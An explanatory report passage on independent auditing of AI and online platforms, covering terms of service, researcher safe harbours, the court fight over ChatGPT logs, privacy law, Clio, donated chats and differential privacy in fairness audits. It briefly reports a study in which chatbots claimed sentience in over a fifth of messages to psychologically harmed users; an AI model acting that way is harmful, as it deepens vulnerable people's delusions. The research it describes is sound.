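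xAI argues that consumers care how well a model performs and that only competitors would benefit from details of its datasets. It has a point, because a public summary detailed enough for an auditor would also be detailed enough for a rival. But an auditor does not need the information to be public. A law that required developers to show it to auditors in confidence would preserve its secrecy, and so weaken the argument that the state had taken the company's property. It might also survive a free speech challenge more easily. Bernal distinguished AB 2013, which makes companies speak directly to the public, from laws that require them to report to the government. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, argues that legislators underestimate how much such drafting choices matter.

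### Terms of service

An auditor who tests a public product without asking the company for anything may still break its terms of service, the contract that users accept when they open an account. Social media companies commonly forbid accounts under false names and scraping, the automated collection of pages or posts. AI companies commonly forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards or using its answers to train competing models. These rules can prohibit ordinary audit methods, such as creating fictitious accounts that differ only in the user's sex to find out whether a job site shows men and women different vacancies.

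The rules also have legitimate purposes. Fraudsters use fake accounts, and scrapers can copy millions of people's profiles without their consent. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the company can't tell from the question whether the user is testing the safeguards or wants the weapon.

In the United States, breaking terms of service is usually not a crime. Researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles of job seekers and employers, but they feared prosecution under the main federal computer crime law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking the websites' terms would not violate that law.

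A company can still sue for breach of contract. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued two non-profits over the scraping of posts for research on hate speech, and a federal judge dismissed the claims in 2024. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that appeal judges also appeared sceptical. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. Even a failed lawsuit takes up a small organisation's time and money. A company can also end most tests without going to court by closing the auditor's account.

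### Two studies of Facebook and Instagram

In 2020, researchers at New York University started the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why each one had appeared. Facebook already had a public archive of political advertisements, but the extension could find ones the company had failed to label as political and show how advertisers had targeted them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to Facebook's research tools.

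Facebook said it was protecting privacy, because the extension collected information about people who had not installed it. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Facebook also cited its obligations under a 2019 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but soon acknowledged that the order had not required the ban. Two days after the ban became known, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to the company that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

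Facebook had reason to be cautious about researchers. Some years earlier, an academic's quiz app had collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and the data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC's order, which came with a $5 billion penalty, followed that scandal. But the NYU extension posed a much smaller risk, because it collected advertisements from people who had chosen to install it. Facebook could have allowed the project on condition that the researchers delete anything that identified a private user.

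AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, was studying Instagram at the same time. About 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on that recorded which posts appeared in their feeds. An early analysis suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook, which owns Instagram, disputed the method. In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated collection and might also violate the GDPR, because the feeds contained posts by people who had not agreed to take part.

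AlgorithmWatch ended the project in July 2021 and deleted the data. It said it could not risk a legal fight with such a large company, but Facebook denied threatening to sue. The GDPR objection was reasonable, because posts by a volunteer's friends are personal data even if the volunteer agrees to share them. But consent is only one of the GDPR's lawful bases, and AlgorithmWatch might have been able to rely on legitimate interests. It said it deleted other users' data as soon as they reached its server. No court or regulator decided whether the study was lawful.

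### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people from legal action if they follow certain rules. In 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook to add one to its terms of service. It would have allowed journalists and researchers to scrape public information and use temporary test accounts for public-interest work, as long as they protected users' privacy. Facebook did not adopt the proposal.

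*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and report dangerous flaws responsibly. Companies would also protect these researchers' accounts. A university or another independent body could vouch for researchers in advance, and those who lost their accounts could appeal. Pre-registration would also let a company know which accounts belonged to testers when it saw requests about nerve agents, for example.

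Companies close accounts far more often than they sue. In late 2023, for example, the image generator Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that it could reproduce scenes from films. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from a ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because it found that much of the difficulty came from companies' terms and account suspensions, which the exemption would not have changed.

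A company can withdraw a voluntary promise or define good faith so narrowly that critical research no longer qualifies, so legislation would be more dependable. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that senators first introduced in 2021, would protect researchers who collect certain data from large platforms if they take steps to protect users' privacy.

A safe harbour would have helped the teams at NYU and AlgorithmWatch, who could already see what they wanted to study. It would do little to help someone audit a sepsis alarm or an employer's hiring tool, because the public can't sign up to use either.

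## Access to chatbot conversations and other logs

An auditor who signs up for a public chatbot sees only their own conversations, while the developer's logs also contain other users' conversations. A log entry usually contains the user's message, the chatbot's answer, the time and the model version. If the system is an agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, the log can also contain the commands it ran.

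Logs show how people use a system, which auditors writing test questions have to guess. They also show how often something goes wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was over a million people a week. OpenAI warned that small changes in its method could change the estimate a lot, and outsiders can't check the estimate without access to the conversations.

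After an incident, the log may be the only evidence of what happened. An auditor can send the same message again, but the new answer may differ from the original because chatbot output is partly random and developers update chatbots often. But logs don't show what a user did after closing the window, and if the company stored only the final answer, nobody can find out later whether a safety filter had raised a warning.

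### Why conversations are hard to anonymise

HIPAA can list 18 identifiers to remove because much of a medical record sits in labelled fields. Chatbot conversations have no such fields, and personal details turn up in unlikely places. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examined conversations that users had agreed to share in exchange for free use of a chatbot, and found identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Software that looks for names and addresses also misses sensitive details that don't identify anyone by themselves, such as sexual preferences and drug habits.

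Details that are harmless on their own can identify a person when combined. In a November court filing, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of AOL, which in 2006 published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. AI has made this kind of identification much easier. In January 2026, the researcher Tianshi Li took 24 interviews with scientists from a dataset that Anthropic had published without names. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked six of the interviews to specific scientific works.

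### From creation to deletion

A ChatGPT conversation is easiest to search in its first month. OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable "30-day tables" before deleting or compressing them, according to a motion by the New York Times and other news organisations that are suing the company over copyright (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI says that after compression it can search only a few details, such as the date. To find every old conversation that mentions a certain bank, it would have to unpack billions of them. An auditor's request for next month's conversations would therefore take much less work to fulfil than a request for last year's.

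OpenAI normally erases "temporary" chats and conversations that users delete within 30 days, but keeps other chats until the user deletes them. Under its August 2025 terms, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user lets it train on them, and for 30 days if not. Google may keep Gemini conversations for up to three years if human reviewers have read them, even after the user deletes them.

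When users delete conversations, the remaining logs are a biased sample. People have most reason to delete the conversations that embarrassed or upset them, and auditors studying harm would want to include those.

Some businesses have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer discards their messages and the model's answers once the model has replied. An auditor then has to ask the business, which may have kept its own copy. Even without such a contract, the developer may say it has no authority to hand over the logs. News Plaintiffs report that OpenAI told the court it has no control over the logs of ChatGPT's enterprise customers.

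The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. Article 5(1)(e) lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, but allows longer storage for research with suitable safeguards. A developer could probably justify keeping a secured sample for a planned audit, but the possibility of some future audit is too vague to count as a purpose.

The AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as the GDPR, provides otherwise. The Act lets regulators request these logs but doesn't give independent auditors the same right.

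Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these apply to hiring tools from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. An employer that keeps logs for only the six-month minimum would have lost half the year's logs by the time an annual auditor arrived. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so the Act doesn't require its developer to keep conversations.

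### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on Times articles and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT's conversation logs could show how often it reproduced the articles. In January 2025 the news organisations suing OpenAI complained that the company was deleting evidence. Ona Wang, the judge overseeing the exchange of evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted.

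OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May 2025, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to preserve all log data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. For European users, the American court's order conflicted with the GDPR's limit on storage.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep those it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to the order quoted by TechRound. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) dates the remaining material to April to September 2025. OpenAI kept conversations from those months that millions of people had tried to delete.

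Meanwhile, the parties argued over how many conversations OpenAI would hand over. The news organisations proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers (those who connect their own software to the model). In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' articles.

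The plaintiffs had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI argued that it made no sense to expose the other 99.99%, in which people had written about their marriages, money and immigration status. It said that removing identifiers reduced the privacy risk but did not eliminate it. It also noted that the Times had claimed journalists' privilege over its own staff's AI logs.

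In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court found that three safeguards were enough to protect users: the cut from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and a court order limiting how the parties could use the material. It considered conversations without any Times text relevant because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein also distinguished the logs from secretly recorded phone calls, since users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, and found no rule that a court must choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence.

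OpenAI's plan would have protected users better, but the plaintiffs would have had to trust a search that their opponent designed and ran, and a search for copied sentences can easily miss a paraphrase. An auditor who is offered filtered logs has the same problem. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, questioned the data collection itself, telling Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*) that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data in the first place.

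News Plaintiffs write that OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the plaintiffs say it still redacted some of their own names and web addresses, making it harder to search for their articles. An audit of financial advice would be hindered in the same way if the software removed the names of banks and the sums of money.

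The plaintiffs also say OpenAI changed the sample they had picked. By their account, it replaced over a million conversations that it had since deleted and another 731,402 because of a processing error, which left too few cases in which ChatGPT had fetched news from the web. They add that since June 2023 OpenAI had held 78 million conversations already stripped of identifiers, while telling the court that preparing 20 million would be slow and costly.

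These are one side's allegations, made in a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July 2026. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and built their case on routine practice. OpenAI had earlier said that the plaintiffs had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025. Whoever is right, it took two years and a second round of sworn testimony to establish what the company could search. An auditor without a court's backing would have had to accept the company's first answer.

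The latest reported ruling on access to the logs went further than Stein's. On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Later logs would mostly have shown how well the filter worked. In early November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

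The Times got these conversations because it had sued. A party to an American federal lawsuit can demand information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, and a judge can punish a refusal. A researcher who wants to know how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice has no legal claim, so they cannot demand the logs this way. The Digital Services Act gives researchers their own right to information, but only from services that the European Commission has designated as very large. Otherwise, researchers need the developer's agreement, which is how METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has read transcripts of models at work.

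The plaintiffs can't use the logs for outside research either, because the protective order limits their use to the litigation. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls that stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant. Someone who noticed bad medical advice while looking for copied articles could not simply publish it. Litigation is also an expensive way to get access. News Plaintiffs count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences.

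### Communications secrecy law

A developer that wants to share conversations voluntarily must also consider laws that protect the secrecy of communications. Both the United States and the EU have such laws, but they were not written with chatbots in mind.

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, bars companies that offer email, messaging or certain online storage to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications. It makes exceptions, for instance where the sender or the intended recipient consents, but none for research or for text with the names removed. If the Act covers chatbots, a developer that gives an auditor users' conversations without consent is breaking federal law.

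There are two good arguments that the Stored Communications Act doesn't stop a chatbot company from disclosing its users' conversations. First, a chatbot company answers messages itself, whereas an email provider carries them to someone else. The chatbot company is therefore arguably the intended recipient, and a recipient may disclose what it receives. Second, the Act's rule on storage and processing services protects only material that a company holds solely to provide those services and has no authority to use for other purposes. That hardly describes a company that trains on its users' conversations. It fits fairly well when a company has promised a business customer never to look at its data, so the Act may protect one customer's conversations and not another's, even if both use the same model.

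Courts have not settled whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot providers. In 2024 a California appeals court held that the Act did not cover Snap and Meta because they use customers' content for their own business purposes, and the state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. OpenAI did not cite the Act in its November 2025 objection. The Act would have been a far stronger defence than a general right to privacy, because courts generally read it as barring civil litigants from getting message contents from a covered provider. OpenAI's lawyers may have doubted that the Act covers ChatGPT, but other companies can still invoke it.

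In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 forbids anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it. Since December 2020 it has covered internet messaging as well as telephone calls. The services it covers must let people communicate with each other, which the legislation describes as an exchange between a finite number of natural persons, so a conversation between one person and a chatbot doesn't easily fit. A group chat that includes a chatbot probably does, at least for the messages people send each other. A chatbot built into a messaging app is harder to classify.

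If the ePrivacy Directive applied, the developer could not rely on legitimate interests alone and would normally need consent or a law specifically allowing the access. A developer can avoid the problem in both places by asking users whether outside auditors may read their conversations, though the auditors would then see conversations only from users who agreed.

### Summaries made by the company

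Some developers analyse conversations themselves and publish only totals. Anthropic's system is called Clio, and Alex Tamkin and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. It works roughly as follows:

1. An AI model reads each conversation in a large sample and writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out anything that identifies the user.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
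3. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model gives each remaining cluster a title and a description, and another check removes clusters that still contain private information.
5. The system arranges the clusters under broader headings, which Anthropic's staff can browse.

A cluster might be labeled "help with household budgets" and listed with its share of all conversations. To test Clio, the researchers ran it on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

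Automatic labels are good enough to show what people mostly talk about, but they are much less useful for measuring harm, which is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations contains dangerous financial advice, and a labeling model catches every case but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 1,000 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, making the problem look about eleven times as common as it is. Subtler labels can also be less accurate. In OpenAI's September 2025 study of ChatGPT use, the automatic labels agreed well with human readers on whether a message was about work but poorly on whether the user seemed satisfied.

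Summaries also omit details an auditor may need. For example, "The user asked how to pay off a loan and the assistant explained" is a fair summary whether or not the explanation was true. Anthropic could also have the model evaluate the answer, but a model that makes mistakes about loans may also fail to detect them.

Clio protects users by dropping small clusters, but this hides conversations that an auditor looking for rare faults would want to read. If a fault affects one conversation in 50,000, a sample of a million conversations contains about 20 cases. With a minimum of 50 accounts per cluster, Clio would either drop those cases or put them in a larger cluster about something else.

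Anthropic published the method behind Clio, so outsiders can run something similar on public collections of conversations. But they can't check which conversations Anthropic included in a given analysis, what instructions the model received, or which results the company decided not to publish. Clio is still much better than nothing, because it lets a company report on use without showing anyone's messages to a stranger. An auditor with a contract could ask to choose the questions and the sample size, while an independent auditor has only what the company publishes.

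### Conversations donated by users

Users can get their own conversations and share them with anyone. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, and Article 20 entitles them to receive the data they provided in a machine-readable format. ChatGPT also has an export button, which works both inside and outside the EU.

In a typical study, a participant requests the export, waits for a link and downloads the file. A program on the participant's own computer then extracts what the study needs and deletes the rest. The participant reviews what is left, removes anything too private and sends the remaining data to the researchers. The researchers don't need the developer's permission, and the participant's consent settles most of the GDPR questions, though the researchers still have to protect or remove details about other people.

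Donated chat logs can reveal chatbot behavior that tests would miss. Jared Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Few testers would have continued a conversation long enough to see this. But many of the participants came from a support group for people with such experiences, and others from news stories, so the study can show how these conversations go wrong but not how often they do.

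Larger studies have a milder form of the same problem. If a share $h$ of users has suffered some harm, and those users are $k$ times as likely to donate as everyone else, the share of harmed people among the donors is

$$\frac{k\,h}{k\,h + (1-h)}$$

If 1% of users have been harmed and they are three times as likely as other users to donate their conversations, a study of the donated conversations would find a rate of 2.9%. If shame made them only a third as likely to donate, it would find 0.3%. Weighting the sample by age or sex doesn't correct this bias, because harm itself affects who donates. The researchers would need to know $k$, the ratio of harmed users' donation rate to that of other users, and only someone with access to the conversations of people who did not donate could estimate it.

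The exports that donors share also leave out deleted and temporary chats, and they may not include the developer's hidden instructions to the model or warnings from its safety filters. Researchers can't easily tell whether a donor has removed a conversation or rewritten an answer before sending the file. The developer could check the file against its own logs, if it still has them and is willing to help.

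## How anonymised, noisy and synthetic data change audit results

A company that won't show an auditor its real records may offer an altered version. It can leave out columns or rows, make the values less precise, release only totals with random noise added, or generate artificial records that resemble the real ones. Each method gives the people in the data some protection but can also change what the audit finds.

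### What each alteration protects

Suppose an employer has 10,000 applications that went through its hiring tool. If the employer removes names and any columns the auditor doesn't need, anyone who steals the file learns less. But if only one applicant was a 58-year-old former pilot with a degree from Lisbon, anyone who knows this about her can still find her row and see what the tool decided. If the employer sends the auditor only a random tenth of the rows, she probably isn't in the file, but if she is, her row is just as easy to recognise.

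The employer can also make the values coarser, for example by replacing exact ages with ten-year bands, until every applicant looks the same as at least four others. An outsider looking for a particular applicant then can't tell which row is hers, but can still learn that the tool rejected her if it rejected everyone who matches her description.

Exact totals can also reveal individuals when someone compares them. If the tool had rejected 31 of 50 disabled applicants by Monday and 32 of 51 by Tuesday, it rejected the applicant added on Tuesday. With enough exact totals about the same people, an attacker can solve them as simultaneous equations to recover many of the underlying records. Random noise prevents this if the company adds enough for the number of totals it releases.

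To make synthetic data, a program learns which values tend to occur together in the real records and then generates new records from those patterns. The new records are not meant to describe real people, but a program that fits the original data too closely can reproduce an unusual person's record almost exactly. Zaccour and colleagues warn that synthetic data may therefore still fall under the GDPR.

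### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. Let $M$ be a method that computes a result and includes some randomness. It satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in whether they include one person, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

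The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people better. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including someone's record can make a given result at most 2.7 times as likely. An outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that the pilot was in the data could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result. That limit is 51% with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 99.995% with $\varepsilon = 10$. *Where to Intervene* (2026), a benchmark of private synthetic data, tests values up to 20. It describes 10 and 20 as weak guarantees in theory, though they may still make real attacks less successful.

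The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number from a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1. The mechanism draws noise $x$ with probability density

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\, e^{-\varepsilon |x|}$$

Moving this curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise, a measure of its typical size, is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ that is about 1.4 people, however many people the count covers.

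Noise of a fixed size matters much more in a small group. If the auditor knows how many people are in a group and wants the share that the hiring tool advanced, the noise has these effects:

| $\varepsilon$ | Typical noise in a count | Effect on the rate in a group of 50 | Effect on the rate in a group of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28 people | 57 percentage points | 0.57 points |
| 0.1 | 14 people | 28 points | 0.28 points |
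| 1 | 1.4 people | 2.8 points | 0.03 points |
| 10 | 0.14 people | 0.28 points | 0.003 points |

Suppose the tool advances 30% of a minority group of 50 and 37% of a majority group of 5,000. The impact ratio is 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the auditor would usually calculate a ratio between 0.66 and 0.96, so the noise alone could determine whether the tool appears to pass. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in slides on its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that this effect on small groups can create or amplify bias.

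A sample of 50 people is too small for a precise audit even without noise. If the tool's long-run rate for the group is 30%, the rate in a sample of 50 would typically differ from it by 6.5 points through chance alone, more than twice the effect of the noise at $\varepsilon = 1$. So if a company offers a reasonable $\varepsilon$, the noise isn't the main obstacle to auditing such a group.

Noise also has an advantage over less formal methods, such as hiding small counts, because an auditor who knows $\varepsilon$ can calculate the noise's effect. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) recommends that advertising platforms switch to differential privacy for this reason.

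### Repeated questions and the limits of the guarantee

If the auditor asks several questions about the same people, the $\varepsilon$ values of the answers add up. The company therefore sets a total, known as the privacy budget, and each answer uses up part of it. If a total of 1 is split equally among 20 questions, each answer gets 0.05. The table's first row then applies, and the answers about a group of 50 become useless.

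The budget also stops the auditor from asking one question a thousand times and averaging away the noise. But privacy losses from questions about separate groups don't accumulate, because each person affects only one of the answers. The employer can release a count for Black applicants and another for White applicants, each at the full $\varepsilon$, if nobody belongs to both groups. An auditor who wants results by race and by sex can often use less of the budget by asking for one table of race by sex and adding up its cells.

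Differential privacy's guarantee covers only what the company releases. Thieves who break into its server still get the original records. The software may also be faulty. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) write in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* that subtle bugs frequently invalidate the theoretical guarantees. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about whole groups. If an audit shows that the tool rejects nearly everyone over 60, people can infer that a 62-year-old applicant was probably rejected, whether or not her record was in the data.

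### A test with known answers

Zaccour and colleagues used two public datasets to simulate audits in which they already knew the results from the unaltered data. The first dataset covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015. The researchers trained a model to predict who would reoffend within three years, and it was right 68% of the time. The second covers 221,702 low-income New Yorkers under 65, and the model predicted who had public health insurance, with 77% accuracy. The researchers kept 30% of each dataset for the auditor, who looked for racial disparities.

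The auditor had one of three levels of access:

- **Totals only.** For each racial group, the auditor gets the number of correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such totals when it investigated the Dutch tax authority's fraud detection for childcare benefits.
- **Records with predictions.** The auditor gets individual records with each person's race and true outcome, and either the model's predictions or permission to query the model. ProPublica had this kind of data on COMPAS.
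- **Records without predictions.** The auditor knows the type of model and its settings, trains a copy on 70% of the records, and tests the copy on the rest.

The researchers used three fairness measures. Statistical parity difference is the gap in rates of positive predictions that Goyal and colleagues also measured. Equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates, meaning the share of actual positives that the model identifies. Average odds difference combines the gaps in true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR):

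$$\text{AOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\text{TPR}_1 - \text{TPR}_0) + (\text{FPR}_1 - \text{FPR}_0)\right]$$

Group 1 is the disadvantaged group. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in this formula, so a model can score zero and still treat the two groups differently.

Both models had fairly small racial gaps. To test large gaps, the researchers reassigned 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other group. This created a large gap of known size, but an artificial one, because each person's assigned race depended on the model's prediction.

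They repeated the experiments on 100 random splits of the data. For each fairness measure, they calculated a 95% range from the unaltered audit data and counted how many estimates from the altered data fell within it. The table shows results averaged over both datasets, all three measures, and the small and large gaps.

| What the auditor received | Estimates within the range, using the model's own predictions | Estimates within the range, using a copy of the model |
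|---|---|---|
| Totals with noise, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 95% | Not tested |
| The same, from only 1,000 records | 18% | Not tested |
| Enough records to test on 30% of the full number | 68% | 69% |
| Records without the least important column | 60% | 25% |
| Records without the six least important columns | 26% | 24% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% | 25% |
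| Records with 20% of key values missing for that group | 6% | 21% |
| Synthetic records | 4% to 9% | Similarly low |

An estimate outside the range can still lead an auditor to the right conclusion, for example if they measure a gap of 12 points instead of 10. The researchers therefore also looked for cases in which the auditor would see a gap that didn't exist, miss a real one, or misidentify the group it harmed.

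### Why noisy totals worked

Noisy totals worked well because these fairness measures depend only on counts, and the counts were large. The recidivism audit included about 3,300 White people, so even at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the noise would typically change the share predicted to reoffend by only about one percentage point. When the audit used all its data and $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.5, every estimate in the main results fell within the expected range.

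The results were much worse with 1,000 records, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ this was mostly because the sample was small. In the recidivism case, 52% to 65% of the noisy estimates fell within the range. Samples of about 1,550 records without noise did no better, at 50% to 59%. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.5 is enough for reliable conclusions from 1,000 records, and that 0.05 is enough with more than 5,000.

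Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023), in *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest*, had already calculated how many more people an auditor would need because of the noise. In their proposal, the auditor chooses a job advertisement and uploads lists of users whose race or sex is known, perhaps because they volunteered. The platform scores how relevant the advertisement is to each user, counts how many people in each group got each score, adds Laplace noise and returns the counts. The auditor sees neither the individual scores nor the algorithm, and the platform doesn't have to collect anyone's race.

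The auditor wants to check that two groups' chances of getting any given score differ by no more than $\alpha$. Let $|A|$ be the number of groups, $|Y|$ the number of possible scores, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. The proof requires this many qualified people in each group:

$$\text{without noise: } n \ge \frac{2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||Y|}{\delta} \qquad \text{with noise: } n \ge \frac{8}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{3|A||Y|}{\delta}$$

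With two groups, 100 possible scores, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the auditor needs 450 people per group without noise and 1,879 with it. Provided $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\alpha/2$, the number needed with noise is usually a little over 4 times the number needed without it, and never more than 6.34 times.

The factor of 4 comes from the proof, which reserves half of the permitted error for noise and half for sampling. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Reserving half for noise is cautious. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and 450 people per group, the noise would typically shift each score's share by only 0.3 percentage points, so the increase in sample size actually needed is probably much smaller than the formula gives.

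The example's fairness threshold is less cautious. Imana and colleagues compare $\alpha = 0.2$ to the 0.8 threshold for impact ratios, but a difference of 20 percentage points can correspond to a very poor ratio. A tool that advances 40% of one group and 25% of another would satisfy $\alpha = 0.2$ with an impact ratio of only 0.63. To check for gaps of five points, the auditor would need to recruit about 7,200 volunteers per group without noise and 30,000 with it.

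The proposal also assumes that the platform uses its real algorithm and reports the scores truthfully. The researchers argue that legal penalties and reputational damage would deter cheating, but they mention that Facebook accidentally gave researchers faulty data in an earlier programme, which undermined the work based on it. An auditor who receives only noisy totals has no records to check for such a mistake. The paper also doesn't settle how a platform should divide the privacy budget between questions or how often to renew it, which matters for audits that return to the same users every year.

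### Why reduced records misled

Using fewer records made the estimates less certain but did not shift them in any particular direction. That uncertainty can still be serious when the true gap is small, because an audit may find bias against the wrong group. In the recidivism case, where the true gap was seven percentage points, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500.

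Missing columns caused a more systematic error. If the auditor runs incomplete records through the model, the model has to predict without information it normally uses. People who differ mainly in the missing column then get similar predictions, and large gaps between groups shrink. The recidivism results became unreliable after the researchers removed five to seven of the 18 columns, starting with the least important. The insurance results became unreliable after they removed two or three. Removing just one important column could mislead the auditor, who might not know it had ever existed.

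A company can avoid much of this problem by recording the model's predictions before it removes any columns. The auditor can then calculate the gap from race, outcome and prediction alone. This doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what the model would have predicted if an applicant had been older, because that requires new queries with complete inputs.

Missing columns also caused larger errors when a company had added noise while training the model. Such noise protects people in the training data but not those in the audit data. It lowered the accuracy of one type of recidivism model from 67% to between 62% and 64%. Audits of these models needed larger samples and, in cases with large gaps, all the columns.

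Missing values can mislead an auditor when they affect one group more than another. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) deleted values from the five most important columns for the disadvantaged group only. This made a model look biased when it had treated the groups almost equally, and made a large disparity look slightly smaller. The paper advises readers to take a disparity seriously even if the auditor's data were imperfect, because incomplete data usually understate it. That is reasonable when columns are missing, but if one group's records have more blanks, the auditor should first check whether the blanks could have produced the disparity.

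In all of these simulations, the auditor knew each person's race and true outcome. An auditor who had to infer race from names would also face errors from wrong race labels.

### Why synthetic data hid disparities

Synthetic data would be convenient for auditors if they worked, because a generator that satisfies differential privacy uses its privacy budget once, and the auditor can then run any number of queries on the records it produces. Zaccour and colleagues tested four generators, training them on 7,500 recidivism records or 20,000 insurance records and producing 100 synthetic datasets for each case.

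Whenever the real data showed a gap, the synthetic data understated it. Data from PrivBayes, a generator that uses differential privacy, always suggested that the model treated both groups equally, whether the real gap was small or large. The other three generators reproduced some of the difference between small and large gaps, but none of their estimates of a large gap fell within the expected range. PrivBayes did well only on equal opportunity in the recidivism case with a small gap, where 81% to 84% of its estimates were within the range because the real gap was close to zero.

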